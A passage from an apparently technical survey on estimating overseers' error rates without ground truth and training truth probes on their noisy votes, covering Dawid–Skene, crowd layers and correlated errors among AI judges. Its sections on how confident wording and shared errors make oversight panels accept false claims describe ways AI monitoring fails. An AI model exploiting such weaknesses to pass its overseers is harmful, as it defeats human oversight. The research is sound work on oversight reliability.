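A table with this property has rank one, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to the b values. The diagonal doesn't fit the pattern because it contains each overseer's own variance, so Parisi and colleagues replace those entries before computing the eigenvector. They take logarithms, which turns each product into a sum, and solve the resulting linear equations for the missing entries. The eigenvector's entries then rank the overseers by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false ones. The entries can also serve as weights in a vote, which on simulated and real data was typically more accurate than most of the individual classifiers and than their majority vote.

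The spectral method finds only the ratios between the b values, not the error rates. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) show that both error rates of every overseer follow from the averages and covariances once the share of true claims is known. They estimate that share either from the triple products or by trying every value and keeping the one that makes the votes most probable. Their version also improves the weights, since the earlier weights came from an approximation for overseers close to chance and undervalue an overseer who is much better than the rest. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies their method to particle collider data.

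In the example with 80% true claims, the averages and covariances are compatible with any share of true claims from 67% to 92%. Below 67%, the first overseer would have to reject a negative fraction of the true claims, and above 92%, they would have to accept a negative fraction of the false ones.

These limits help explain a result in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019). The paper proves that pairs of overseers are enough if, for every class, some overseer almost never assigns that class by mistake. For claims, this means one overseer who almost never accepts a false claim and one who almost never rejects a true claim (the same person could do both). The upper and lower limits on the share then nearly meet. Nobody has to know who these overseers are, but every other overseer must have labeled enough claims in common with them. The paper therefore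 suggests assigning claims so that every pair of overseers labels some of the same ones.

Pairs are attractive because their frequencies take less data to estimate than those of triples. The gain in accuracy over ordinary EM has been small. In the later survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, it was less than one percentage point on each of the three crowdsourced datasets, all of which Zhang and colleagues had also used.

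### Which class is the true one

The mirror-image problem described for EM affects all of these methods. In the three-overseer solution, the votes give only b², so when b² is 0.64, b could be 0.8 or −0.8. In the example with 80% true claims, no amount of voting data can rule out the mirror image, in which 20% of the claims are true and the first overseer accepts 35% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones.

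An outside assumption has to settle the matter, and researchers have chosen different ones. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most of the classifiers are better than random. Bonald and Combes require that the b values have a positive sum, and Hanada and Futami require that one designated overseer is better than chance. These assumptions can conflict. For example, if a panel has accuracies of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the b values add up to 0.6, so the rule of Bonald and Combes gives the right answer. But in the mirror image the accuracies are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55, so two of the three overseers beat chance. Anyone who assumed that most overseers beat chance would choose the mirror image and get nearly every label backwards.

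It seems safe to assume that most overseers beat chance on ordinary claims. The assumption is less safe for hard claims on which even good overseers are often wrong. It also concerns only average accuracy over all the claims, so a panel can satisfy it even if its members tend to get the same kinds of claims wrong.

### Two overseers and two groups of claims

Two overseers can be enough to reveal the error rates if the claims come in two groups. Hui and Walter described this design in 1980 for diagnostic tests, and it is still popular in veterinary medicine. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests are conditionally independent given the animal's true status. For claims, the groups might be statements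 from textbooks and statements from an internet forum. Each group supplies three independent frequencies of label pairs, so the two groups supply six, which matches the number of unknowns (four error rates and each group's share of true claims).

Hanada and Futami form the groups from a classifier's score. They wanted to check whether an existing classifier was well calibrated (whether about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are really positive) when the only available labels were unreliable. They choose a threshold in advance or on separate data, and items above it form the high group and the rest the low group. The classifier can be badly calibrated, and each group can contain both true and false claims. For a group g with a share π_g of true claims, the equations are

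P(1 accepts) = π_g(1 − r₁) + (1 − π_g)a₁

P(2 accepts) = π_g(1 − r₂) + (1 − π_g)a₂

P(both accept) = π_g(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + (1 − π_g)a₁a₂

Writing them for both groups gives six equations. Hanada and Futami prove that these equations have exactly one solution if both overseers are better than chance, each group contains both true and false claims, and the share of true claims differs between the groups.

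The design resolves the ambiguity about B and C. Suppose 80% of the claims in the high group are true and 40% in the low group. The votes would then look like this:

| | High group | Low group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B accepts | 68% | 44% |
| C accepts | 62% | 46% |
| Both accept | 46% | 26% |

From the low group to the high group, B's acceptance rate rises by 24 points and C's by 16. Both increases come from the larger share of true claims, so b_C must be 16/24, or two thirds, of b_B. This rules out accuracies of 0.9 for B and 0.65 for C, which would make the ratio three eighths.

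The covariance of B and C is 0.46 − 0.68 × 0.62 = 0.0384 in the high group and 0.0576 in the low group. Dividing by two thirds replaces b_C with b_B and leaves π_g(1 − π_g) · b_B², which is 0.0576 and 0.0864. Now let x be B's probability of accepting a false claim and y the probability of accepting a true one. B's overall acceptance rate in each group lies between x and y, and its distances from the two multiply to exactly these numbers:

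(0.68 − x)(y − 0.68) = 0.0576

(0.44 − x)(y − 0.44) = 0.0864

The solution is x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, which are B's correct rates. C's rates and the two shares follow from the other equations.

The assumption most likely to fail is that error rates are the same in both groups. A classifier's score depends on features of the claim, and overseers may react to the same features. If both the classifier and B favour long, confident answers, the false claims in the high group will be the ones B is most likely to accept. Suppose B accepts 30% of false claims in the high group and 20% in the low group, with everything else as before. Solving the six equations gives 18% for B's rate, which is lower than either of the real values. The mistake would go unnoticed, because six equations with six unknowns leave no spare equation to check the answer against. A third group would help, since it adds three equations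 and only one unknown.

Hanada and Futami tested the approach on four tabular datasets, with two to four simulated annotators and a version of EM that uses several score groups at once. On census income data, the classifiers' average calibration error was 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting their scores to match the annotators' average vote raised the error to 9.2 points, while correcting the votes for the estimated error rates before adjusting lowered it to 0.8. This is encouraging, but the simulated annotators flipped labels at fixed rates, as the method assumes. A harder test used three human labels per image from CIFAR-10N, a public image dataset, with error rates estimated from the votes alone. Adjusting to the raw votes again made calibration worse, and adjusting to the corrected votes improved it.

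### How many claims it takes

Even when the error rates are identifiable, estimating them can take a lot of data. The triple formula divides by b_B · b_C, which is close to zero when B and C are weak, so a small sampling error in that product can change the result a lot. The table shows roughly how many claims are needed to estimate the first overseer's accuracy with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.025, using the usual large-sample approximation and assuming symmetric, independent errors.

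| Accuracies of the three overseers | From votes alone | With true labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1,000 | 140 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 7,300 | 380 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 39,000 | 140 |
| 0.9, 0.55, 0.55 | 630,000 | 140 |

The hardest case is a good overseer with two weak colleagues, which is also where weighting the votes would help most. With 1,000 claims, the standard error for the good overseer in the third row would be about 0.16, and the formula would often return an accuracy above 1. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, because Bonald and Combes prove that, in the worst case, the number of claims any method needs grows with the fourth power of 1/b, where b describes the best pair available for comparison. Halving b therefore multiplies the number of claims by 16, as it does between the last two rows. They also show that it becomes difficult to decide which class is "true"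 when the sum of the b values is barely above zero.

In the spectral method, the error in the ranking shrinks with the square root of the number of claims and with the sum of the squared b values, so adding an informative overseer makes the estimates for all the others more stable.

Even good overseers' error rates are hard to estimate when one class is rare. All covariances contain the factor π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half of the claims are true and about 0.02 when 98% are. To compute an overseer's rate of accepting false claims, Jaffe and colleagues also multiply a number estimated from the covariances by √(π / (1 − π)), which is 7 when 98% of the claims are true. An error in that number becomes seven times larger in this rate and seven times smaller in the rate of rejecting true claims. The estimates are therefore worst for the rate of accepting false claims, which matters most when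 the purpose is to catch a few false claims among many true ones. Part of the problem is a lack of examples, since 1,000 claims include only 20 false ones when 98% are true.

The two-group design is unreliable when the groups have similar shares of true claims. If the shares were 62% and 58% instead of 80% and 40%, B's acceptance rate would differ by only 2.4 points between the groups. With 500 claims in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so sampling error can leave the equations without a valid solution. Hanada and Futami offer a fitting method that always returns error rates between 0 and 1, but they warn that such constraints don't make up for groups that are too similar.

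Studies of diagnostic tests show roughly how much data may be needed. For a trial of a tuberculosis test in cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* presents results for 80,000 samples. About 40,000 would be enough if the test had the same error rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals, but if the rates differed, assuming they were equal would bias the estimates for both groups.

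## From aggregated labels to a trained probe

The estimated error rates help a probe only if they change what it trains on. Researchers can aggregate the votes and train on the result, train on the raw votes with a loss that allows for overseers' mistakes, or fit the probe and the error rates together. This choice affects how many votes the probe needs and how well its scores work as probabilities, but it matters less than whether the overseers' mistakes depend on anything about a claim besides its truth.

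### Training on aggregated labels

The simplest route takes the probability qᵢ that the Dawid–Skene method gives claim i and puts it into the logistic loss in place of the true label:

loss = −qᵢ · log pᵢ − (1 − qᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ) is the probe's score. Rounding qᵢ to a hard label of 0 or 1 before training would throw information away. In the panel of A, B and C, a claim that B and C accept and A rejects has a probability of 0.51. If that were rounded to 1, the claim would affect the probe as much as one that all three accept. Each claim changes w in proportion to (q − p)h, so a label of 0.51 barely moves a probe whose score is 0.5. For training software that takes only hard labels, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Learning From Crowds* that the example be copied, so that a label of 0.8 becomes eight copies marked "true" and two marked "false".

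*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a project by Card and colleagues that trained a language model on aggregated labels. At least two people judged the tone of each of 3,643 passages about immigration from speeches in the US Congress. A statistical model that allows for annotator bias turned the judgements into probabilities, which served as weights in training the language model. The trained model agreed with the aggregated labels about 65% of the time, a figure that doesn't measure how often those labels were themselves wrong.

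A probe that fits these aggregated labels also gives scores too close to the middle, though in the right order, because Dawid–Skene starts from the same probability π for every claim, whatever its activations. Even when the activations leave no doubt that a claim is true, A, B and C sometimes reject it, so the average label for such claims is only 0.87. For claims that are certainly false, the average is 0.13. In general, the average label is 0.13 plus 0.73 times the real probability that the claim is true.

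### Correcting for known error rates

A single overseer's votes have the same kind of distortion. Take an overseer who accepts false claims at a rate of 0.2 and true ones at 0.9. If claims with certain activations are true with probability m, the overseer accepts them with probability

0.9m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.7m

A flexible probe trained on many of these votes would output this number instead of m. The number rises with m, so the claims keep their ranking and only the threshold changes, from 0.5 to 0.55. (A linear probe can't match the curve exactly, because its sigmoid covers the full range from 0 to 1, so its ranking may shift slightly.) With enough votes, errors that depend only on the true label therefore do little harm.

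We can recover m itself by replacing each vote with (vote − 0.2) / 0.7, so that an acceptance becomes 1.14 and a rejection −0.29. On average, these corrected labels equal the true label. For a true claim the average is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and for a false one it is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The logistic loss is linear in the label, so using the corrected label in place of q gives, on average, the loss that the true label would give. Hanada and Futami used this loss in their recalibration experiments.

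The correction makes the labels noisier. For C, who is right 70% of the time, the corrected labels are 1.75 and −0.75. Hanada and Futami take a weighted average of the panel's corrected labels, weighting each overseer by the inverse of the variance of their noise. A gets about 70% of the weight, B 22% and C 8%.

A more serious problem is that the corrected loss has no lower limit. For an accepted claim it equals −1.14 log p + 0.14 log(1 − p), which falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 1. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any set of labels on up to 4,096 claims, so training could lower the loss indefinitely by pushing each score towards 0 or 1 to match the vote. Hanada and Futami prevent this by keeping the scores away from 0 and 1. Another option is to correct the prediction instead of the vote. The probe's score p implies that the overseer will accept with probability 0.2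 + 0.7p, and the ordinary logistic loss compares this probability with the actual vote. That loss never falls below zero, and with enough data its minimum is still at p = m.

Majority voting can discard information that these methods keep. Suppose many AI judges each accept 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The majority will accept nearly everything, so a probe trained on the majority label would learn nothing. A probe trained on the share of judges who accept each claim could still rank the claims correctly, because that share averages 0.95 for true claims and 0.60 for false ones. Separating true from false would then require a threshold of 0.775, halfway between the two averages.

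### Fitting the probe and the error rates together

Both routes so far estimate the error rates from the votes alone. Activations could help, because a claim that resembles many others the panel has accepted is more likely to be true. Raykar and colleagues use this by changing one term in the Dawid–Skene model. The probe's score for each claim takes the place of the common prior π:

P(votes on claim i) = pᵢ · Tᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · Fᵢ

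Tᵢ is the probability of these votes if the claim is true, and Fᵢ is their probability if it is false. Both are products over the overseers, as before. The algorithm is again EM:

1. Set each qᵢ to the share of overseers who accepted the claim.
2. Re-estimate every overseer's error rates from the qᵢ, with the same weighted counts as in Dawid–Skene.
3. Train the probe on the qᵢ with the logistic loss.
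4. Compute new probabilities, qᵢ = pᵢTᵢ / (pᵢTᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)Fᵢ).
5. Go back to step 2 and stop when the numbers settle.

In log-odds, step 4 is a sum:

ln [qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)] = w · hᵢ + Σ ln [(1 − rⱼ) / aⱼ] − Σ ln [(1 − aⱼ) / rⱼ]

This is the earlier weighted vote, but the probe's raw score replaces the prior's log-odds. If only A accepts a claim, the votes alone give a probability of 0.49, and a probe score of 0.9 raises it to 0.90. If all three accept, a probe score of 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90. Using the probe's score also removes the pull towards the middle. When the model is right and the probe's score is the real probability of truth, the new labels average to exactly that score.

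Raykar and colleagues tested the algorithm on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, with biopsy results as the correct labels. They simulated five radiologists, two of them good and three only a little better than chance. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random malignant region above a random benign one. Joint training reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.915 for training on biopsy results and 0.882 for training on majority labels. In a separate comparison, joint training scored 0.905 and aggregating the labels before training scored 0.884. The simulated radiologists erred at fixed rates, as the method assumes, but another test used four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions. There the AUC was 0.879 for joint training and 0.828 for majority labels, though 75 lesions are too few to say much about the size of the gap.

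The algorithm by Raykar and colleagues did worse than simpler methods on another dataset, LabelMe, which contains photographs of eight kinds of scene. Online workers had given 1,000 of the photographs an average of about 2.5 labels each. In *Learning from Multiple Annotators by Incorporating Instance Features*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that the algorithm classified 75.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 80.7% for training on majority labels and 83.3% for training on Dawid–Skene labels. A neural-network version of joint EM reached 84.0%, so the type of classifier may explain much of the difference.

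### Crowd layers and what they can identify

Running EM with a neural network means training the network again in every round. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, avoid this with a "crowd layer", an extra layer with a few adjustable numbers for each overseer. In the form that is easiest to interpret, the layer turns the probe's score into a prediction of each vote:

P(overseer j accepts claim i) = (1 − rⱼ)pᵢ + aⱼ(1 − pᵢ)

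Gradient descent adjusts w, r and a together to reduce the logistic loss on the actual votes. After training, the user discards the extra layer and keeps the probe.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, studied when this recovers the right answer. They found that the overseers don't have to be conditionally independent, because the loss treats each vote separately. It depends on how each overseer's acceptance rate varies with the activations, not on whether two overseers agree on a claim. The method instead assumes that, once the true label is fixed, the error rates don't vary with the activations.

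Even then, several solutions can fit. Suppose the real scores p range from 0 to 1 and the overseer accepts 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones. A probe with less extreme scores, 0.1 + 0.8p, and a better overseer who accepts about 11% and 99% would predict the same votes. To rule this out, Ibrahim and colleagues make two further assumptions. First, some claims must have activations that make them almost certainly true, and others activations that make them almost certainly false (near-anchor points). Second, the panel must contain specialists. With unlimited data, it is enough for one overseer never to accept a false claim and one never to reject a true one. Their theorem for limited data is stricter. With only two classes, it requires one nearly perfect overseer, which a panel judging hard questions is unlikely to have.

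They can drop the specialists by adding a loss term that favors spread-out predictions, which picks the most decisive probe among all the solutions that fit. If the real scores only range from 0.2 to 0.8, as they might on hard claims, the method will stretch them to cover 0 to 1 and estimate that the overseer accepts 34% of false claims and 76% of true ones. The probe would be overconfident but would still rank the claims correctly. For true/false claims, only the scale of the scores and, as always, which end means "true" are ambiguous. Li and colleagues settle which end means "true" by starting from overseers who are mostly right, and they warn that otherwise the classifier's outputs may not correspond to the true labels even at the minimum loss.

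*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) concludes that a two-class problem needs at least three noisy labels per item. The crowd layer can work with fewer because the assumption about near-anchor points supplies the missing information.

Accuracy on test data shows how much the details matter. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, online workers labeled LabelMe and a set of music clips, while five weak machine classifiers labeled 5,000 handwritten digits:

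| Method | LabelMe | Music | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on majority labels | 79.6% | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| Train on Dawid–Skene labels | 78.3% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Crowd layer | 81.4% | 65.5% | 51.3% |
| Joint training with spread-out predictions | 85.9% | 67.1% | 85.9% |

The LabelMe column is the most relevant to truth probes, because the researchers trained a small network on features from a large pre-trained one. Joint training helped on LabelMe, though the plain crowd layer scored less than two points above majority labels. On the digits, it scored 32 points below them. Each machine classifier there labeled a random tenth of the images, so about four in five of the labeled images had only one label. Dawid–Skene therefore had few agreements to use, and the plain crowd layer had no basis for selecting among its many solutions.

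### When errors depend on the claim

Everything so far assumes that an overseer is equally likely to catch any false claim. Raykar and colleagues note in a footnote that this isn't entirely true of radiologists, since some are better at finding certain kinds of lesion.

In a hypothetical panel biased toward confident wording, every overseer accepts 90% of true claims, 10% of plainly worded false ones and 60% of confidently worded false ones. Half of the claims are true, and half of the true claims and half of the false ones are worded confidently, so the wording carries no information about truth. Yet the overseers accept 75% of the confident claims and 50% of the plain ones. If a linear probe trained on their votes can read both truth and confidence perfectly from the activations, it will put a weight of 3.2 on truth and 1.7 on confidence. Confident false claims will then score 0.53, so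 a threshold of 0.5 will classify them as true.

Adding overseers makes the majority label worse. A majority of nine accepts 73% of the confident false claims, and a majority of 101 accepts 98%. With enough overseers, the majority accepts almost exactly the claims that are true or confident. Dawid–Skene produces the same label with a large panel, because grouping the confident false claims with the true ones fits the votes better than grouping them with the other false ones. It would then estimate that the overseers accept 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, when they actually accept 90% and 35%.

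A real probe will probably detect style more easily than truth. Suppose the activations reveal the wording perfectly but point to the correct truth value only 80% of the time. A probe trained on the raw votes has weights of 1.6 on truth and 1.3 on confidence. If the probe is instead trained on the majority label of a huge panel, every confident claim is labeled "true", and the weight on confidence grows without limit. That probe ranks every confident false claim above every plain true one. A penalty on large weights would slow this growth, but relying on confidence would still improve the fit to the labels.

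Correcting for average error rates doesn't solve the problem. With the correct averages of 90% and 35%, the corrected labels average 0.45 for confident false claims and −0.45 for plain ones. These values cancel out over all false claims, but the probe still learns the difference between confident and plain claims.

One could let the error rates vary with the claim. *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2012) makes each annotator's reliability a function of the item's features and fits that function by EM along with the classifier. Li and colleagues add a similar feature-dependent part to a crowd layer. They first train with the same error rates for every image, then freeze those rates and let the new part adjust them for each image. On LabelMe this raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.9%.

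Such a model has too much freedom, because it can fit the votes on confident claims by assuming either that confidence easily fools the overseers or that confident claims are more often true. The 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues calls it "fundamentally challenging" to recover both functions from their product. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, have a positive result for the restricted case where error rates are fixed for most items and deviate only on occasional outliers. According to the survey, two annotators are then enough to identify the correct classifier. The paper's method scored 92.1% on one image dataset with human labels, compared with 87.4% for the crowd layer. The result is useful if outliers are rare, but in the example above, the panel's weakness affects a quarter of all claims.

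### The probe as a witness

In joint training the probe acts as an extra member of the panel. It is valuable because it gives an estimate for every claim and may use information that the overseers lack. When there are only two overseers, which is too few to identify the error rates, the probe might also seem to provide the third member needed.

The identification results for three witnesses require the probe's mistakes to be independent of the overseers' mistakes, given the true label. But the probe learned from the overseers' votes, which can break this independence in two ways.

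One problem is memorization. Suppose A and B accept a claim and C rejects it, which gives odds of about 15 to 1 that it is true. A probe with thousands of weights may reproduce this label. Step 4 of the joint algorithm then multiplies the probe's odds by the odds from the votes, as if the two were separate evidence, and gets about 240 to 1. After another round the odds are over 3,000 to 1, although nobody has provided new information.

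Cross-fitting prevents this. It divides the claims into five parts, trains the probe on four of them, and uses it to score the fifth, repeating until every claim has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on the votes for it. An overseer's random mistake on a claim then can't affect the probe's score for that claim. Hanada and Futami tried cross-fitting when estimating error rates for a fixed classifier, and it was no more accurate than using all the data for every step. But they were fitting only a handful of numbers to 8,000 examples, while a linear probe on a large model has far more parameters with which to memorize its training labels.

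The other way is through habits the overseers share, which cross-fitting does not correct. If the overseers favor confident wording, they do so in all five parts, so a probe trained on four parts learns the habit and applies it to the fifth.

The panel that falls for confident wording shows how misleading the result can be. Take two of its overseers and a probe that accepts every claim that is true or confident. Put the three into the formulas for conditionally independent witnesses, with unlimited data:

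| | Calculated | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of claims that are true | 72% | 50% |
| False claims each overseer accepts | 10% | 35% |
| True claims each overseer accepts | 83% | 90% |
| False claims the probe accepts | 11% | 50% |

Nothing in the calculated column looks suspicious, because all the values are valid probabilities and would fit two decent overseers and an excellent probe. The Hui–Walter design has the same weakness if it uses the probe's scores to divide the claims into two groups.

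Model Bootstrapped EM, an algorithm from *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), relies on the classifier even more heavily. It treats the classifier's predictions as the true labels when it estimates each worker's error rates. This lets it learn from a single label per item, but any systematic error the classifier has picked up from the workers then lowers their estimated error rates. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, it had the best accuracy of all the methods on the music clips, at 69.0%, but only 28.1% on the digits.

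A probe trained without the panel's votes, such as one trained on easy claims that people can verify, would be a better check on the panel. Its errors could still coincide with the panel's if the language model's representation of truth is mixed up with its representation of confident wording.

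## How correlated the errors of real overseers are

The panel that falls for confident wording was hypothetical. With real overseers, the problem is more or less serious depending on how often they are wrong about the same claims. Researchers describe this with three numbers, all calculated by comparing votes with true labels. The measurements therefore come from benchmarks with known answers and may not carry over to the hard claims people want a probe for.

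### Three measures of shared error

The simplest measure is the correlation between two overseers' errors. If the overseers are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the claims, and both are wrong on a share e₁₂, the correlation is

r = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

The correlation between two overseers' errors is 0 when the errors are independent. If each overseer is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.25 means that both are wrong on 8% of the claims, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

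A shared lean towards one answer also makes errors correlated, although it doesn't violate conditional independence. The agreeable judges from the previous section accept 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If half the claims are true, the errors of two such judges have a correlation of 0.34, because both make most of their errors on false claims. A correlation violates Dawid–Skene's assumptions only if it persists within the true claims or within the false ones.

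The effective number of votes converts the average correlation into a panel size. The share of a panel that is wrong varies from claim to claim, and if k overseers err independently, the variance of that share is proportional to 1/k. A correlation of r between every pair makes the variance 1 + (k − 1)r times larger, which is what one would expect from an independent panel of size

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

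For nine overseers with an average correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the result is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more overseers of the same kind would help little, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, or 2.56.

This number is a weaker guide to the majority's accuracy than it seems. Suppose each overseer is wrong on 5% of easy claims and 45% of hard ones, half of the claims are hard, and the errors are otherwise independent. This mix alone produces a correlation of 0.21, which limits any such panel to 4.7 effective votes. Yet a majority vote of a thousand such overseers would be right about almost every claim, because each overseer is right 55% of the time even on hard claims.

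The all-wrong rate is the share of claims on which every overseer is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if this rate is β, no method that picks one of the overseers' answers can be right on more than a fraction 1 − β of the claims. A low rate doesn't guarantee good labels, because the rate doesn't count claims on which eight of nine overseers are wrong. Adding an overseer who flips a coin also halves the rate on true/false claims without adding any information.

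### Nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports all three measures for a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer for each item.

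| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

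The predictions for independent judges come from a simulation that drew the nine votes independently. It used each judge's actual rate of giving each label to items of each correct class, at three levels of difficulty. The real majority fell short of these predictions by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points. A common lean towards one label can't explain the shortfall, because the simulation reproduces each judge's lean. Within each correct class of MNLI, the effective number of votes was still only 1.85 to 2.40.

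All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Many of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which human annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity explains only part of the correlation, because the panel was worth just 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed.

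When all nine judges gave the same MNLI label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. This is the most worrying result for training a probe. Dawid–Skene assigns unanimous items probabilities close to 0 or 1, so these errors would enter the training set as some of its most confident labels.

Replacing majority vote with other aggregation methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. Dawid–Skene did worse than majority vote on MNLI. On AlphaNLI it gained 0.8 points, which closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the best result of any method that worked consistently. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, measured on true labels, changed the result by at most 0.2 points. This was a weak test because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to them were almost equal. Weights based on the correlations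 between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The paper concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not the algorithm. That seems too strong for SNLI, where relying only on the best judge would have closed almost half of the gap, although finding that judge required the true labels.

### Stronger models share more errors

Nine judges are a small sample of the available models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results for 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with 13% and 33% if models picked wrong options at random.

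Even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. That explanation is less convincing for the most extreme case, in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

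The measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of these questions, and 36 of them did on six others. On a panel that labels claims, overseers with different wrong answers would tend to reject each other's answers, so few false claims would get every vote. But they would also tend to reject a claim that states the correct answer, because it contradicts their own.

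Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on their errors. On HELM, sharing a developer went with 2 more points of agreement, while being one standard deviation above average in accuracy went with about 13 more points when it was true of both models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies:

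similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. The two results are not independent evidence, because both use the same Hugging Face leaderboard, but the same trend appears in HELM. Choosing more accurate overseers should therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

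An overseer's errors also depend on how similar it is to the model that wrote the claims. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. An overseer's error rates on claims from textbooks may therefore understate how often it accepts false claims from another AI.

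Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

### Why pairs say little about the whole panel

Chen proves that, for three or more overseers, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Three overseers can be right or wrong in eight patterns, which leaves seven free probabilities. The three error rates and the three rates at which pairs err together give only six constraints on those probabilities.

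To see what remains free, raise the probability of every pattern with an odd number of errors by some amount, and lower the probability of every other pattern by the same amount. Any outcome for a pair, such as "both wrong", combines one pattern of each kind (the third overseer is either right or wrong), so its probability stays the same. The all-wrong rate changes, because three is odd. Chen's own example uses overseers who are wrong half the time, but the construction also works for overseers who are right 80% of the time:

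| Overseers who are wrong | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 56% |
| Exactly one | 12% | 36% |
| Exactly two | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 8% |

In both panels, every pair of members has an error correlation of 0.25 and the effective number of votes is 2. But the majority is wrong on 24% of the claims in Panel 1, whose members never all fail together, and on only 8% in Panel 2.

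Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to see how far the errors of a whole panel depart from what pairwise correlations predict. Of the 330 problems that every model had answered, there were 17 (5.2%) that all 67 got wrong. Chen compared this rate with the prediction of a standard statistical model, which gives each AI model a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and counts the answer as wrong when the score falls below a threshold. When the correlations between scores are set to reproduce the pairwise errors, the statistical model predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1% if every pair has the same correlation and 2.3% if each pair has its own. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models, from no gap for two models to an observed rate 2.5 times the prediction for all 67.

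Seventeen events give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors may also have inflated it. If the grading program fails to recognise the correct answer to a problem, it marks every model wrong, which looks just like a shared failure. Chen's best model solved only 83.6% of these problems, whereas the majority of 12 answers from Qwen3-235B, a version of which is in Chen's pool, was correct on 95.2% of the full set in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). But on Chen's programming problems, where test cases decided whether each program was correct, all 18 models also failed on 5 of 63, about three times the predicted rate.

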